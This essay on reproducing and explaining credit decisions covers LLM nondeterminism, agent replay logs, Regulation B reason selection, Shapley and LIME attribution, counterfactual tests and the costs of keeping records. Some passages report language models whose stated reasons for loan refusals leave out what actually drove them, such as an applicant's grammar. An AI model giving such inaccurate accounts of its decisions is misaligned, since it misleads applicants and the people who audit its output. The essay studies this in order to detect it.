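Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but in a loan file the first difference could just as well be between "stable" and "declining".

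Hardware and batch size can affect a model's output too. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits, the variation disappeared on that test and nearly disappeared on other tests.

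A bank that runs an open model on its own servers can largely prevent it from giving different answers to the same input. When Thinking Machines Lab made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The bank would still have to keep the same hardware and software, and it can't impose any of this on a vendor.

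### How much outputs vary on financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three financial tasks, 16 times for each combination of model, task and setting. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical text every time. On questions about company filings, the rate of identical output was 75% for Llama 3.3 70B, 56% for Mistral Medium and 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the five. With only 16 runs, the true rate for GPT-OSS-120B could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%.

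They conclude that only small models are repeatable enough for regulated work. I don't think the evidence supports that, because Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 235 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B. How a vendor runs a model seems to matter more than its size. The test also counted any change in wording as a difference, but a lender cares much more about a change in the recommendation.

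*Replayable Financial Agents* tested agents on made-up compliance alerts and data errors. The table shows how often every run of a case reached the same decision.

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, compliance alerts | 3 | 68% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, data errors | 3 | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance alerts | 8 | 86% | 92% |
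| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 26% |

The Gemini and GPT-OSS runs were at temperature zero, while Claude ran at its default setting, which allows some randomness. More runs also make full agreement less likely. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs will in only 43%. The figures may also include errors from the software that read the decisions, which filled in a default answer when it couldn't find one.

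In July 2026, the same researcher tested newer models. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 similar cases, also at default settings. On average, 94–95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case. A case in which one of the three runs differs still counts as 67%, so the decision may have changed at least once in up to about 15% of cases for Terra and 17% for Sonnet 5, which is no clear improvement on Sonnet 4. When the comparison included the agents' queries to their tools and the results, only 45–52% of runs followed the most common path.

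Models that return a choice and a probability instead of prose seem more consistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of five such models. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of questions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, about 3% of verdicts on one test changed at least once over five passes, always where the average probability was within 10 percentage points of the 50% threshold. A lender using such a model would have the most trouble reproducing recommendations for applicants near the cutoff, where a tiny change in the probability can reverse the outcome.

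None of these tests involved real credit decisions, so a lender has to measure how much its own system varies, and should do so while the model is still available.

### Playing back stored responses

A bank can avoid the model's variability by storing each response and reusing it when it replays a decision. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that does this. During a replay, the agent's program runs again, but it gets the stored response instead of calling the model or a tool, if the new request has the same fingerprint as the old one. In strict mode, the replay stops at the first event that differs from the log.

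*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out what such a replay needs. It must use the same starting point, code and settings. The bank's own software has to behave identically when it gets identical responses, though the model doesn't have to be repeatable. The log must hold everything from outside that affected the run, including the order in which the agents acted, and the software must check each request before it returns a stored response.

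This record shows what each agent read and wrote, and in what order, but not whether the model would write the same thing again. Products use the word "replay" both for showing the record and for running the model again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, calls rerunning a prompt a month later "a new experiment" and offers five kinds of replay. The one named "exact" reruns nothing and only reports whether a run meets the conditions for repetition. Another, named "semantic", scores how similar two texts look and ignores what they mean. An earlier paper on the same recorder, *NovaFabric* (2026), promises identical results only for the mode that substitutes stored responses. A bank that buys a replay feature should therefore find out what the feature reruns, if anything.

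### Reproducing an output and explaining it

If the bank replays the application and gets a score of 190 again, it has confirmed the total, but it must still compare the applicant's points with a benchmark to identify the main reason for the refusal. Replaying a machine-learning model might return a 9% risk of default without showing what raised it, and two attribution methods may then identify different factors. Even if a language model produces the same memorandum 1,000 times, the memorandum could be wrong, and the repetition may not show what the output was based on.

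Identical decisions can also rest on different evidence. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated the same data error in all three runs after using the same tools in the same order. But in one run it worded its search for past fixes differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. Anyone who compared only the decisions and the tool names would have missed this difference.

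A failed replay doesn't prove that a stated reason was false, either. If the model writes a different memorandum in November, the reason in the March version may still be correct, but the bank has to support it with other evidence.

### What replay can do that records can't

Records contain only what somebody decided to store. Suppose the bank discovers in November that its software has been misreading missing card limits, affecting 300 of 10,000 files. No log lists the people the bank wrongly refused as a result. If the bank has the old reports and scorecard, it can rerun the 300 files with the correct limits and write to everyone whose recommendation changes. Commonwealth Bank presumably did something similar to count the overdraft customers it should have declined.

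A rerun can also show what would have happened if one fact had been different. The bank can change only the applicant's utilisation and see at what level she reaches 200 points. The EU's Court of Justice suggested giving applicants this kind of answer.

With language models, the same method can reveal influences that the stated reasons leave out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a loan applicant with a credit score of 584. The model rejected her application when it contained frequent grammatical errors, citing the credit score, but approved it when the English was flawless and the finances were the same, citing her low debts and stable profession. Both reasons were plausible, so a record of either run alone would not have shown that the grammar affected the decision.

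One pair of answers could differ by chance, so the bank should run each version many times. If the model rejects 18 of 20 applications with errors and five of 20 without, chance is an unlikely explanation. The bank also needs a working model, because stored responses can't show how the model would respond to new text. *The Log is the Agent* allows a run to branch off after a shared beginning, but any output after a changed fact is new. The recorder in *NovaFabric* has an experimental mode for such changes, where changing a model response affects the rest of the rerun, but changing a tool response does not. A bureau report would normally arrive as a tool response, so that mode couldn't yet show what an agent would have done with the corrected late payment.

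Finally, replay can check the records themselves. If the stored inputs and scorecard give 196 but the file shows 190, something in the file is wrong or missing, even if its chain of fingerprints is intact. But a replay that takes everything from one log may miss what the log left out. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs by two small models, and the repeated records still agreed with each other perfectly. Comparing them with a separate list, which the software had written as each call finished, exposed all 48 deletions. For the 190-point applicant, the bureau's list of enquiries, which the bank can't edit, would show whether the bank fetched her report on 3 March.

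## Checking that a stated reason is the real one

Suppose the bureau's list matches the bank's log, nothing is missing, and the replay returns 190 points. The bank now knows exactly what its system did, but it still can't fill in the notice, because the same 190 points support two different sets of reasons and US rules allow both.

The reasons a bank gives for a credit decision depend on whom it compares the applicant with. The bank can make those reasons possible to check by fixing the comparison in advance, storing it with the decision, and testing whether the output changes when the factor cited as a reason changes. This works well for scorecards and fairly well for machine-learning models. It is harder with language models and people, since both can give a convincing reason that had little to do with the decision.

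### Two lawful methods and two different notices

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of Regulation B's official commentary, describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a score, but doesn't require any particular method. The first picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The second uses the average for all applicants.

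Suppose the bank's averages are as follows.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passing | Her shortfall | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing credit lines | 40 | 60 | **20** | 46 | 6 |
| Payment record | 45 | 62 | **17** | 49 | 4 |
| Debt relative to income | 55 | 50 | −5 | 76 | **21** |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 30 | −20 | 69 | **19** |
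| **Total** | **190** | **202** | **12** | **240** | **50** |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method selects her use of credit lines and her payment record, while the second selects her debt and the length of her credit history. The two notices share no reasons, although the data, the scorecard and the decision are identical.

Both notices are true. The first accounts for the 12 points between her and someone who barely qualified, and the second for the 50 points between her and the average applicant, who scores 40 points above the cutoff. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a comparison close to the cutoff. They reason that a notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, and is meant to show her where she fell short of qualifying. That seems right, but the second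 notice can still help her, because on a scorecard ten more points for lower debt would get her to 200 just as ten more for lower card balances would.

The two methods can give completely different reasons, and the commentary also accepts other methods whose results are similar to either. A lender that can choose a method after seeing the results can therefore choose the reason that is hardest to contest. To prevent this, the lender should choose one method beforehand and use it for every applicant.

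The decision record has to include the method, the reference group and the averages. The commentary allows a lender to calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, so they may be three years old or from last month. The commentary also doesn't define "slightly above". People who scored 200 to 205 may have different averages from people who scored 200 to 220, so the record also needs the score range the lender used.

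### How attribution methods divide up a score

On a scorecard, the shortfalls come from simple subtraction. A machine-learning model has no points to subtract, so the lender needs an attribution method.

Suppose a model estimates a 12% risk of default for an applicant and 4% for an approved borrower used as the reference. They differ in two ways, as the applicant uses more of her available credit and has a late payment. If the lender changes only the reference borrower's credit use to match the applicant's, his estimated risk rises to 6%. If it adds only the late payment, his estimated risk rises to 5%. If it makes both changes, his estimated risk rises to 12%.

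How much of the eight-point difference is due to utilisation? If utilisation changes first, it adds two points and the late payment adds six. If the late payment changes first, it adds one point and utilisation adds seven. The Shapley method averages the two orders, which gives utilisation 4.5 points and the late payment 3.5. In general, let v(S) be the model's output when the factors in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. With J factors, the contribution of factor j is

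φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (J − |S| − 1)! / J! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. The contributions always add up to the whole difference, which is a large part of the method's appeal. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, is a family of programs that calculate or estimate these values.

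LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear equation to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights in that equation are the explanation. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different weights unless the lender saves and reuses the random seed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a fairness test on synthetic data, which is only indirect evidence about loan refusals.

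### How often the leading reason changes

Even an exact Shapley calculation can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much this matters in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They simulated credit records, trained a decision-tree model on them, and explained the scores of 400 declined applicants in each of five simulated populations. They compared each applicant first with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 who had narrowly passed and whom the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant.

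Changing the reference group changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. When the reference group stayed fixed and the true formula behind the simulated defaults replaced the model, the leading reason changed for 7%. The choice of reference group therefore affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did.

One applicant, chosen because the change was so large, had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit. The contributions are in log odds, and smaller factors make up the rest of each total.

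| | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Their average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of her late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of her revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of her file's age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in score | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant's credit utilisation can't explain the gap between her and people who use as much of their credit as she does, but it explains most of the gap between her and people who have also paid late. A simulation can't show how often the explanation depends on the comparison group at a real bank, but any bank can repeat the comparison on its own refusals.

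The file-age row shows how an accurate reason can still mislead. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet in the random comparison its age counted against her and was the second-largest contribution. The researchers had built the simulation so that a newer file lowered the risk of people with high utilisation. A notice that named "length of credit history" would have matched the model, but she would surely have read it as "too short". The law lets a lender leave out the direction, but a lender that wants its reasons understood should include it.

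#### Factors that work together

Attribution methods also need a rule for factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The procedure ranks groups of factors by their Shapley contributions relative to an approved profile. Suppose a short history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the short history and the high utilisation, giving each 2. A notice with two reasons then names the late payments and the enquiries.

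Yet correcting the utilisation alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, as in the missing-limit case, she would have no reason to check it after reading the notice. The method can be defended on the grounds that it avoids counting the same 4 twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not require either way of handling such effects, so the lender has to justify its choice.

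#### Reasons that depend on how the model was trained

Two models built from the same data can be about equally accurate and still rely on different factors. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes how to check for this by training 100 models of credit card default from different random starting points and comparing each factor's SHAP value and rank across them. A lender can do the same with its own model before using it.

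If an applicant's leading reason varies from one of these models to the next, the notice can still be accurate, because it has to describe only the model that refused her. But she and the reviewer would be mistaken to treat that reason as a finding about her finances.

### Models that need no second calculation

A bank can avoid much of this by using a model that people can read directly. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such models white-box and give linear and logistic regression as the standard examples. On a scorecard, the points are the calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it.

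Faults are also easier to see in a readable model. Bauer and colleagues recall an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, which its developers would have missed without a tool for explaining its output. If the model had been a scorecard that listed snow as a factor, the first person to read it would have rejected it. The example also supports the use of explanation tools, since one of them revealed the fault, but finding a fault in a model takes less precision than ranking the reasons for one person's refusal.

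The objection to using simple models is that they predict less accurately, which harms borrowers as well as banks. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple and complex models on 39,239 loans made through LendingClub, a US online lender, between 2007 and 2011. They measured accuracy partly with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap at any cutoff between the share of defaulters a model would reject and the share of good borrowers it would reject. The gap was 28.8 percentage points for logistic regression, a simple model, and 40.4 for XGBoost, a widely used and more complex decision-tree method.

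Suppose both gaps are widest at a cutoff that rejects 30% of good borrowers. Logistic regression would then reject about 59% of future defaulters and XGBoost about 70%. Among 10,000 borrowers with the 14% default rate in these data, XGBoost would avoid roughly 160 more defaults without rejecting more good borrowers. Better models may also help people whom traditional data describe badly. Bauer and colleagues mention recent immigrants and refugees, who often have no local credit history.

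But this comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy a lender loses by using a readable model. The logistic regression gave each numerical factor a single weight, so the factor's effect could only follow a straight line. A conventional scorecard splits each factor into bands with their own points, so it can follow a curve. A lender can also add a few combinations by hand, such as a late payment on a heavily used card. It should compare the less readable model with the best scorecard it can build, using its own applicants. If the accuracy gap is small, the scorecard is the better choice because the lender avoids the argument over attribution. It still has to choose a reference group, as the two notices for the 190-point applicant show.

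### Reasons written by a language model

Language models readily produce well-written explanations of credit decisions. Geng and colleagues tested how closely such explanations match the calculation behind a score, using GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 500 loans from the LendingClub data.

In one test, the language models received a finished ranking of the factors and had to return it as a list. They made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, changing "Past 2 Years" in a factor's name to "Past 2 Months". In the other test, they saw the borrower's data, the predicted risk and the outcome of the loan, but no ranking, and had to name the four most important factors themselves. On average, only 6% to 23% of their choices were among the real top four. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get about 17% right, and three of the six combinations of language model and scoring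 model did worse than that. With two worked examples, the range rose to 18–52%.

Part of the mismatch may come from the ranking the language models had to match. For logistic regression, the researchers multiplied each weight by the borrower's value, apparently without comparing that value with other borrowers' values, so a factor could rank high merely because everyone's value is large. The language models also had no access to the scoring model, so their answers could only be guesses based on what usually matters in credit models. A newer language model would have the same limitation.

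This suggests how a lender could divide the work. The scorecard or attribution method picks the reasons, a language model may put them into readable English, and ordinary software checks that every factor in the letter is on the approved list. A person should also read a sample of the letters, because the copying test covered only lists of names and didn't show whether a language model writing full sentences would also get the direction of each factor right.

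#### When the language model made the recommendation

Stated reasons are harder to check when an agent recommends refusal and then explains its own recommendation. The explanation is more generated text, so the agent has no clear advantage over an outside observer. Its training data contain many explanations of why banks refuse loans, so it can produce a plausible one whether or not the factors it names affected the recommendation.

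Two 2026 papers described earlier support this doubt. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the model's stated reasons never included the grammar that had changed its decision, and *Who Does What?* reported explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions. A convincing explanation is therefore no evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

Asking the agent to write its reasoning before its recommendation helps somewhat, because the recommendation can then depend on that reasoning. But it can also depend on anything else in the file, including the grammar. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the written reasoning decided the outcome, contributed to it, or made no difference.

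### Reasons given by people

The reasons that human reviewers give deserve the same doubt. The Chinese loan officers described earlier made worse decisions late on Fridays, but probably none of them recorded the approaching weekend as a reason. They needn't have been lying, because a tired officer who reads that a borrower's income is irregular may sincerely believe that this was the reason for the decision.

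The US requirement that creditors give reasons for their decisions was partly a response to dishonest reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite legislative history in which lawmakers expected that creditors who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. This works only if the explanations are true. Otherwise, a lender can refuse an applicant because of her race and give "length of employment" as the reason.

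A bank can rule out some false reasons from its own records. If a reviewer cites the payslip but the log shows that he never opened it, the payslip was not his reason. What he wrote before he saw the score is better evidence than what he wrote afterwards, when he knew which conclusion he had to justify. If his provisional view includes "contract ends in two months", he at least noticed the contract before seeing the score. Neither that note nor a letter from the applicant's employer confirming the date proves that the contract decided the matter.

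### Changing the named factor to see whether the output moves

The most direct check on a stated reason is to change the factor it names, keep everything else the same, and run the application again. If the result barely changes, the reason is doubtful. The table shows this check for both notices for the 190-point applicant, with her points replaced by the averages each notice used.

| Change | Notice naming credit lines and payment record | Notice naming debt and length of history |
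|---|---|---|
| Replace the first named factor | 210, approve | 211, approve |
| Replace the second named factor | 207, approve | 209, approve |
| Replace both | 227, approve | 230, approve |
| Keep both, replace the other two | 165, refuse | 200, approve |

Both notices pass the first three tests, since improving any of the named factors would have got her the loan. The last row shows whether the named factors would have been enough for a refusal if she had been average in every other way. Those in the first notice would have been enough, but those in the second would not, because she would have landed exactly on the cutoff.

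Shanklin and colleagues prove that testing an explanation by removing the factors it names and testing it by keeping only those factors can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the right test depends on the claim being made. Removal seems more useful for a refusal notice, because the applicant wants to know what to correct or improve. A bank that tells an examiner "these two factors alone were enough to refuse her" needs the test that keeps only the named factors.

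The changed file has to describe a borrower who could exist. If the bank lowers her utilisation from 90% to 30% but leaves a balance of $2,700 on a $3,000 limit, the data contradict each other. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by changing the balance, limit and utilisation together, but then the test can't show which of the three to name in the notice.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a real reason. Suppose a model applies a single penalty to anyone with a recent default or bankruptcy, and one applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the penalty in place, so both look irrelevant. The bank can catch this by also changing factors in pairs. A scorecard with four factors needs four single changes and six pairs, and even a model with 24 factors needs only 300 runs for each applicant.

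The same test can catch a reason that is close to the truth but wrong. In the withdrawn Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) described an algorithm that refuses an applicant because of her profession. A notice that said "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender used profession to predict future income. Regulation B still requires accurate reasons. To test the notice, the lender changes the profession and keeps the income the same, then changes the income and keeps the profession the same. If only the change in profession moves the score, the lender has to name profession as the reason, and then ask whether it should be using that factor at all.

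#### Language models and reviewers

With a language model, the bank again has to run each version many times. Suppose the agent writes a memorandum recommending that the bank refuse a company because of thin cash reserves. The bank triples the reserves everywhere they appear in the file and runs both versions 20 times each. If the agent refuses the original 18 times and the changed version 17 times, the reserves probably made little difference. They could still be a good reason for refusal if the company has another problem that is serious enough by itself, so the next step is to change that too. The bank should also vary facts that are not in the memorandum, because the most important reasons may be missing from it.

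A reviewer who has already judged a file can't judge it again independently, but a bank can give different versions of it to different reviewers. Suppose it prepares 20 test files in two versions, one with a permanent job and one with a contract that ends in two months. Ten reviewers each see one version of every file, chosen at random, so that each version gets 100 reviews. If they refuse 60 of the applicants on short contracts and 35 of those with permanent jobs, the short contract raised the refusal rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 38. The 200 reviews take about 67 hours in total. This result shows that short contracts influence this group of reviewers, which makes "contract ends in two months" a believable reason when one of them gives it. No test can establish whether the contract decided a particular refusal.

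## Choosing what to record and what to leave for reconstruction

Tests can show how reviewers generally respond to a short contract, but a note such as "contract ends in two months" takes seconds to write and is about the specific applicant who is asking. But a bank pays to keep records on every decision, including the great majority that nobody asks about, while reconstruction costs almost nothing until someone asks.

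A bank should record whatever it couldn't recover later and recompute the rest. That means recording only a few items for a scorecard, but most of what an agent read and wrote. The law sets a minimum, so the bank decides what to keep beyond it and for how long.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Recording at the time | Reconstruction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High for whatever the software captured, though it also preserves false entries | Exact for a scorecard with saved inputs; guesswork where inputs or a reviewer's thoughts are lost |
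| Running cost | Some on every decision | Almost none, apart from keeping old models usable |
| Cost per inquiry | Low | High, because analysts have to piece the case together |
| Speed of answer | Minutes or hours | Days to months |
| Privacy | More personal data that can leak or outlive its purpose | Less stored data, but staff may have to fetch new data about the person |
| Exposure in litigation | The other side can obtain the file, and the bank can defend itself with it | Fewer documents, and less to answer a claim with |
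| Resistance to later rewriting | Good, if entries are chained and an outsider holds a fingerprint | Poor, because staff already know which outcome they have to explain |
| Dependence on vendors | Low once the bank has its own copy | High if a vendor runs the model |
| New questions | Only those that the stored facts happen to cover | Many, while the inputs and the model survive |

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that a record written after the decision may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it from a rationalisation. US courts similarly let government agencies elaborate on the reasons they gave for a decision, but not add new ones. This rule doesn't bind banks, but an examiner has the same grounds for suspicion when a bank first explains a March refusal in November.

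Reconstruction usually handles new questions better than a record does, but it can't recover options that nobody wrote down. *Brain API* (2026) lists six questions an auditor might ask about an automated decision. An auditor could answer only two of them from an ordinary approval log, but all six from a fuller record that included the alternatives. The score means little because the test covered only ten decisions and used the paper's own questions, but the problem is real. If an agent considered offering the applicant $6,000 before it recommended refusing her request for $8,000, the bank won't find that out in November unless the agent's record includes it.

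### A break-even rule

Let r be the cost of recording one decision, p the chance that someone later asks about it, C the cost of reconstructing it, q the chance that the reconstruction fails, and L the bank's loss if it does. Recording pays when

r < p × (C + q × L)

Suppose 0.5% of decisions lead to an inquiry, a reconstruction costs $400, and there is a 10% chance that it fails and costs the bank $5,000. The threshold is

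0.005 × ($400 + 0.10 × $5,000) = $4.50

so recording is worth up to $4.50 a decision. If someone still has to spend $50 worth of time finding and reading the record, the threshold falls to $4.25.

Most of r is people's time. At $60 an hour, the two minutes a reviewer takes to write a reason cost $2, while storing a credit report for five years costs far less than a cent. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule to each item in the record separately.

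| Case (all figures assumed) | Chance of inquiry | Reconstruction cost | Expected loss from failure | Threshold per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | 0.5% | $400 | 10% of $5,000 | $4.50 |
| Personal loan, rare inquiries | 0.05% | $400 | 10% of $5,000 | $0.45 |
| Agent's recommendation, hard to reconstruct | 0.5% | $2,000 | 60% of $5,000 | $25 |
| Large company facility | 5% | $10,000 | 10% of $500,000 | $3,000 |

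When inquiries are rare, the reviewer's $2 note costs more than it saves, but storing the inputs still saves money. The bank may want the note anyway, to help it write refusal notices and to encourage careful review.

The rule counts only the bank's losses, so a bank that follows it will record too little. If an applicant loses $3,000 whenever the bank can't work out that it refused her by mistake, including that loss, with the same 10% chance, raises the threshold from $4.50 to $6.

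#### When one inquiry covers every file

The rule also treats inquiries as if they came one at a time, but the most expensive ones tend to cover a whole class of loans.

After the US housing crash, regulators had mortgage companies hire consultants to review old foreclosure files. The consultants had charged nearly $2 billion by the time the reviews ended in January 2013, or roughly $20,000 a loan, according to an estimate from two members of Congress in HuffPost's *GAO Foreclosure Report Finds Bank Regulators Failed To Provide 'Key Oversight'*. A $9.3 billion settlement with 11 companies replaced the unfinished reviews. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that borrowers who asked for a review at the start waited nearly a year for an update. It also reported that regulators considered the projected cost of finishing the reviews when they negotiated the cash part of the settlement,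 which GAO put at $3.9 billion.

Better records wouldn't have saved all of that money, because the consultants also had to judge whether each borrower had suffered harm. But if reconstruction costs $20,000 instead of $400, the threshold for the personal loan rises to about $100.

Such inquiries can also reach back many years. Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA (2026), confirmed a scheme to compensate car buyers after courts found that lenders had unlawfully failed to disclose important information. The scheme covers agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024, according to the FCA's briefing for analysts, and faced a legal challenge in May. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the exposure of captive lenders, which belong to car makers, to fall substantially, "subject to the availability of evidence". A lender that can still prove what happened in 2009, for example,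 may therefore owe less.

Suppose the invented bank estimates a 1% chance that a regulator will order it to review every decision from one year. At the same $900 a file, this adds $9 to the threshold, raising it to $13.50. An estimate based only on complaints would miss two-thirds of the value of keeping records.

### When an agent leaves megabytes behind

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured the data that eight frameworks for building agents left on disk after an agent answered questions about a set of documents. One framework left nothing, and the others left between 0.32 and 5.10 MB per task. In a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 KB, but one task left 131 MB.

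Storage cost is rarely a reason not to record. At an assumed 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 131 MB for five years costs about 20 cents, and storing 715 KB costs about a tenth of a cent. At $900 per inquiry, the 131 MB record is worth storing if at least about one decision in 4,500 leads to an inquiry.

Large records take more staff time, because someone has to search them, remove other people's data before releasing them, and find every copy when they are due for deletion. Some agent frameworks save the whole conversation again at every step, so the record grows much faster than the number of steps. In one test, an agent that read a 2 KB status file 200 times left 323 MB of saved data. An agent that checks a borrower's loan conditions every working day could produce as much within a year.

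Much of the recorded content is repetition. When Yu and colleagues stored each piece of content once and referred back to it afterwards, the records shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 and still passed every restoration test. Size was also a poor guide to usefulness. The OpenAI Agents SDK kept 0.33 MB per task and LangGraph kept 5.10 MB, and both kept enough to restore the exact conversation behind each step, while CrewAI kept 0.32 MB and did not.

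A bank can also record decisions in too much detail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that logging every fragment of generated text produces thousands of events with no visible decision among them. It recommends one record for the smallest step in which a single actor receives a defined input and produces something another component uses. In a mortgage application, that would mean one entry for the income check, with the documents it used and the figure it passed on.

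### The case against keeping so much

The GDPR doesn't let a lender keep identifiable data for longer than it needs, but a chained log is supposed to make every removal visible. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) notes this conflict for records on a blockchain and says they need a hybrid design that holds some of the data elsewhere. A lender can do the same by chaining only the fingerprints of documents such as payslips and keeping the documents themselves in an ordinary store, where it can delete them without breaking the chain.

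The fingerprint of a short value can still reveal the value. Anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches the fingerprint of the applicant's utilisation. The software should therefore combine the value with a long random number before it calculates the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the data.

Storing a reference instead of a copy also reduces the personal data in the decision record, but this works only if the source keeps old versions. The record can point to the bank's own archive for the payslip, but not to the credit bureau for the report.

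#### Leaks and deletion dates

Every stored file can leak. If the chance of a leak is 1% each year and each exposed record costs the bank $20, keeping a record for five years adds $1 to r, a substantial part of a $4.50 threshold. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the main log hold only fingerprints and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. They would also log each export so the bank could see who had taken what.

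A fixed deletion date limits the damage further, but no single date suits every record. Five years would roughly match the time US applicants have to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but a British lender that deleted its 2007 car loan records after five years would have none to show the FCA now. A lender could keep the agreement and its disclosures for longer than the bank statements, which reveal much more about the borrower's life and are less likely to matter in such a dispute.

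#### Documents that help the other side

In a US lawsuit, the applicant's lawyers can usually demand the relevant documents, including a reviewer's careless note. A lender that expects its files to show unlawful refusals may well save money by keeping none. This is a good reason for the law to require records rather than let lenders decide based on cost.

A lender whose decisions are mostly sound has more to lose from a missing file than from a kept one, because without the file it can't show why it refused someone. It can delete old files, but it should apply the same cutoff date to all of them and stop deleting relevant ones when it expects a lawsuit or an investigation. If it deletes only the embarrassing ones, a court may assume they would have hurt its case.

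#### Staff who write for the file

People behave differently when they know someone may read what they write. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems in various industries. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 thought the change was positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

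The respondents were volunteers from an online panel and mostly not credit staff, so the percentages may not apply to a bank. A chained log would expose the bulk changes, but it wouldn't help with a reviewer who writes "all documents considered" because that sounds safer than admitting doubt. Asking reviewers for one fact from the file, as suggested earlier, would help. The bank should not punish reviewers for an honest "not sure". It should also keep these notes out of performance rankings, or reviewers will start writing them for their managers.

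#### Files that only look complete

An examiner who sees a tidy file may conclude that somebody made the decision properly. Brandes created 164 defective versions of three invented records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every version with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose fields for the claim, the rule, its limits and the route for a challenge were all empty. A false record passed this check and three stricter ones.

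Real records can contain just as little explanation. Brandes also examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. The exact number is uncertain because a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

A bank therefore has to test some files against evidence from outside the log, such as the bureau's list of enquiries. It should also record why any evidence is missing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a record distinguish evidence withheld by policy from evidence the system never captured. Otherwise, an examiner who finds no bank statement in a file can't tell whether the bank deleted it on schedule or never asked for it.

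### What many records show together

A single file may explain a refusal, but it takes many files to show whether a system treats groups of applicants differently. If the records are detailed, a bank can also find the step where the difference starts.

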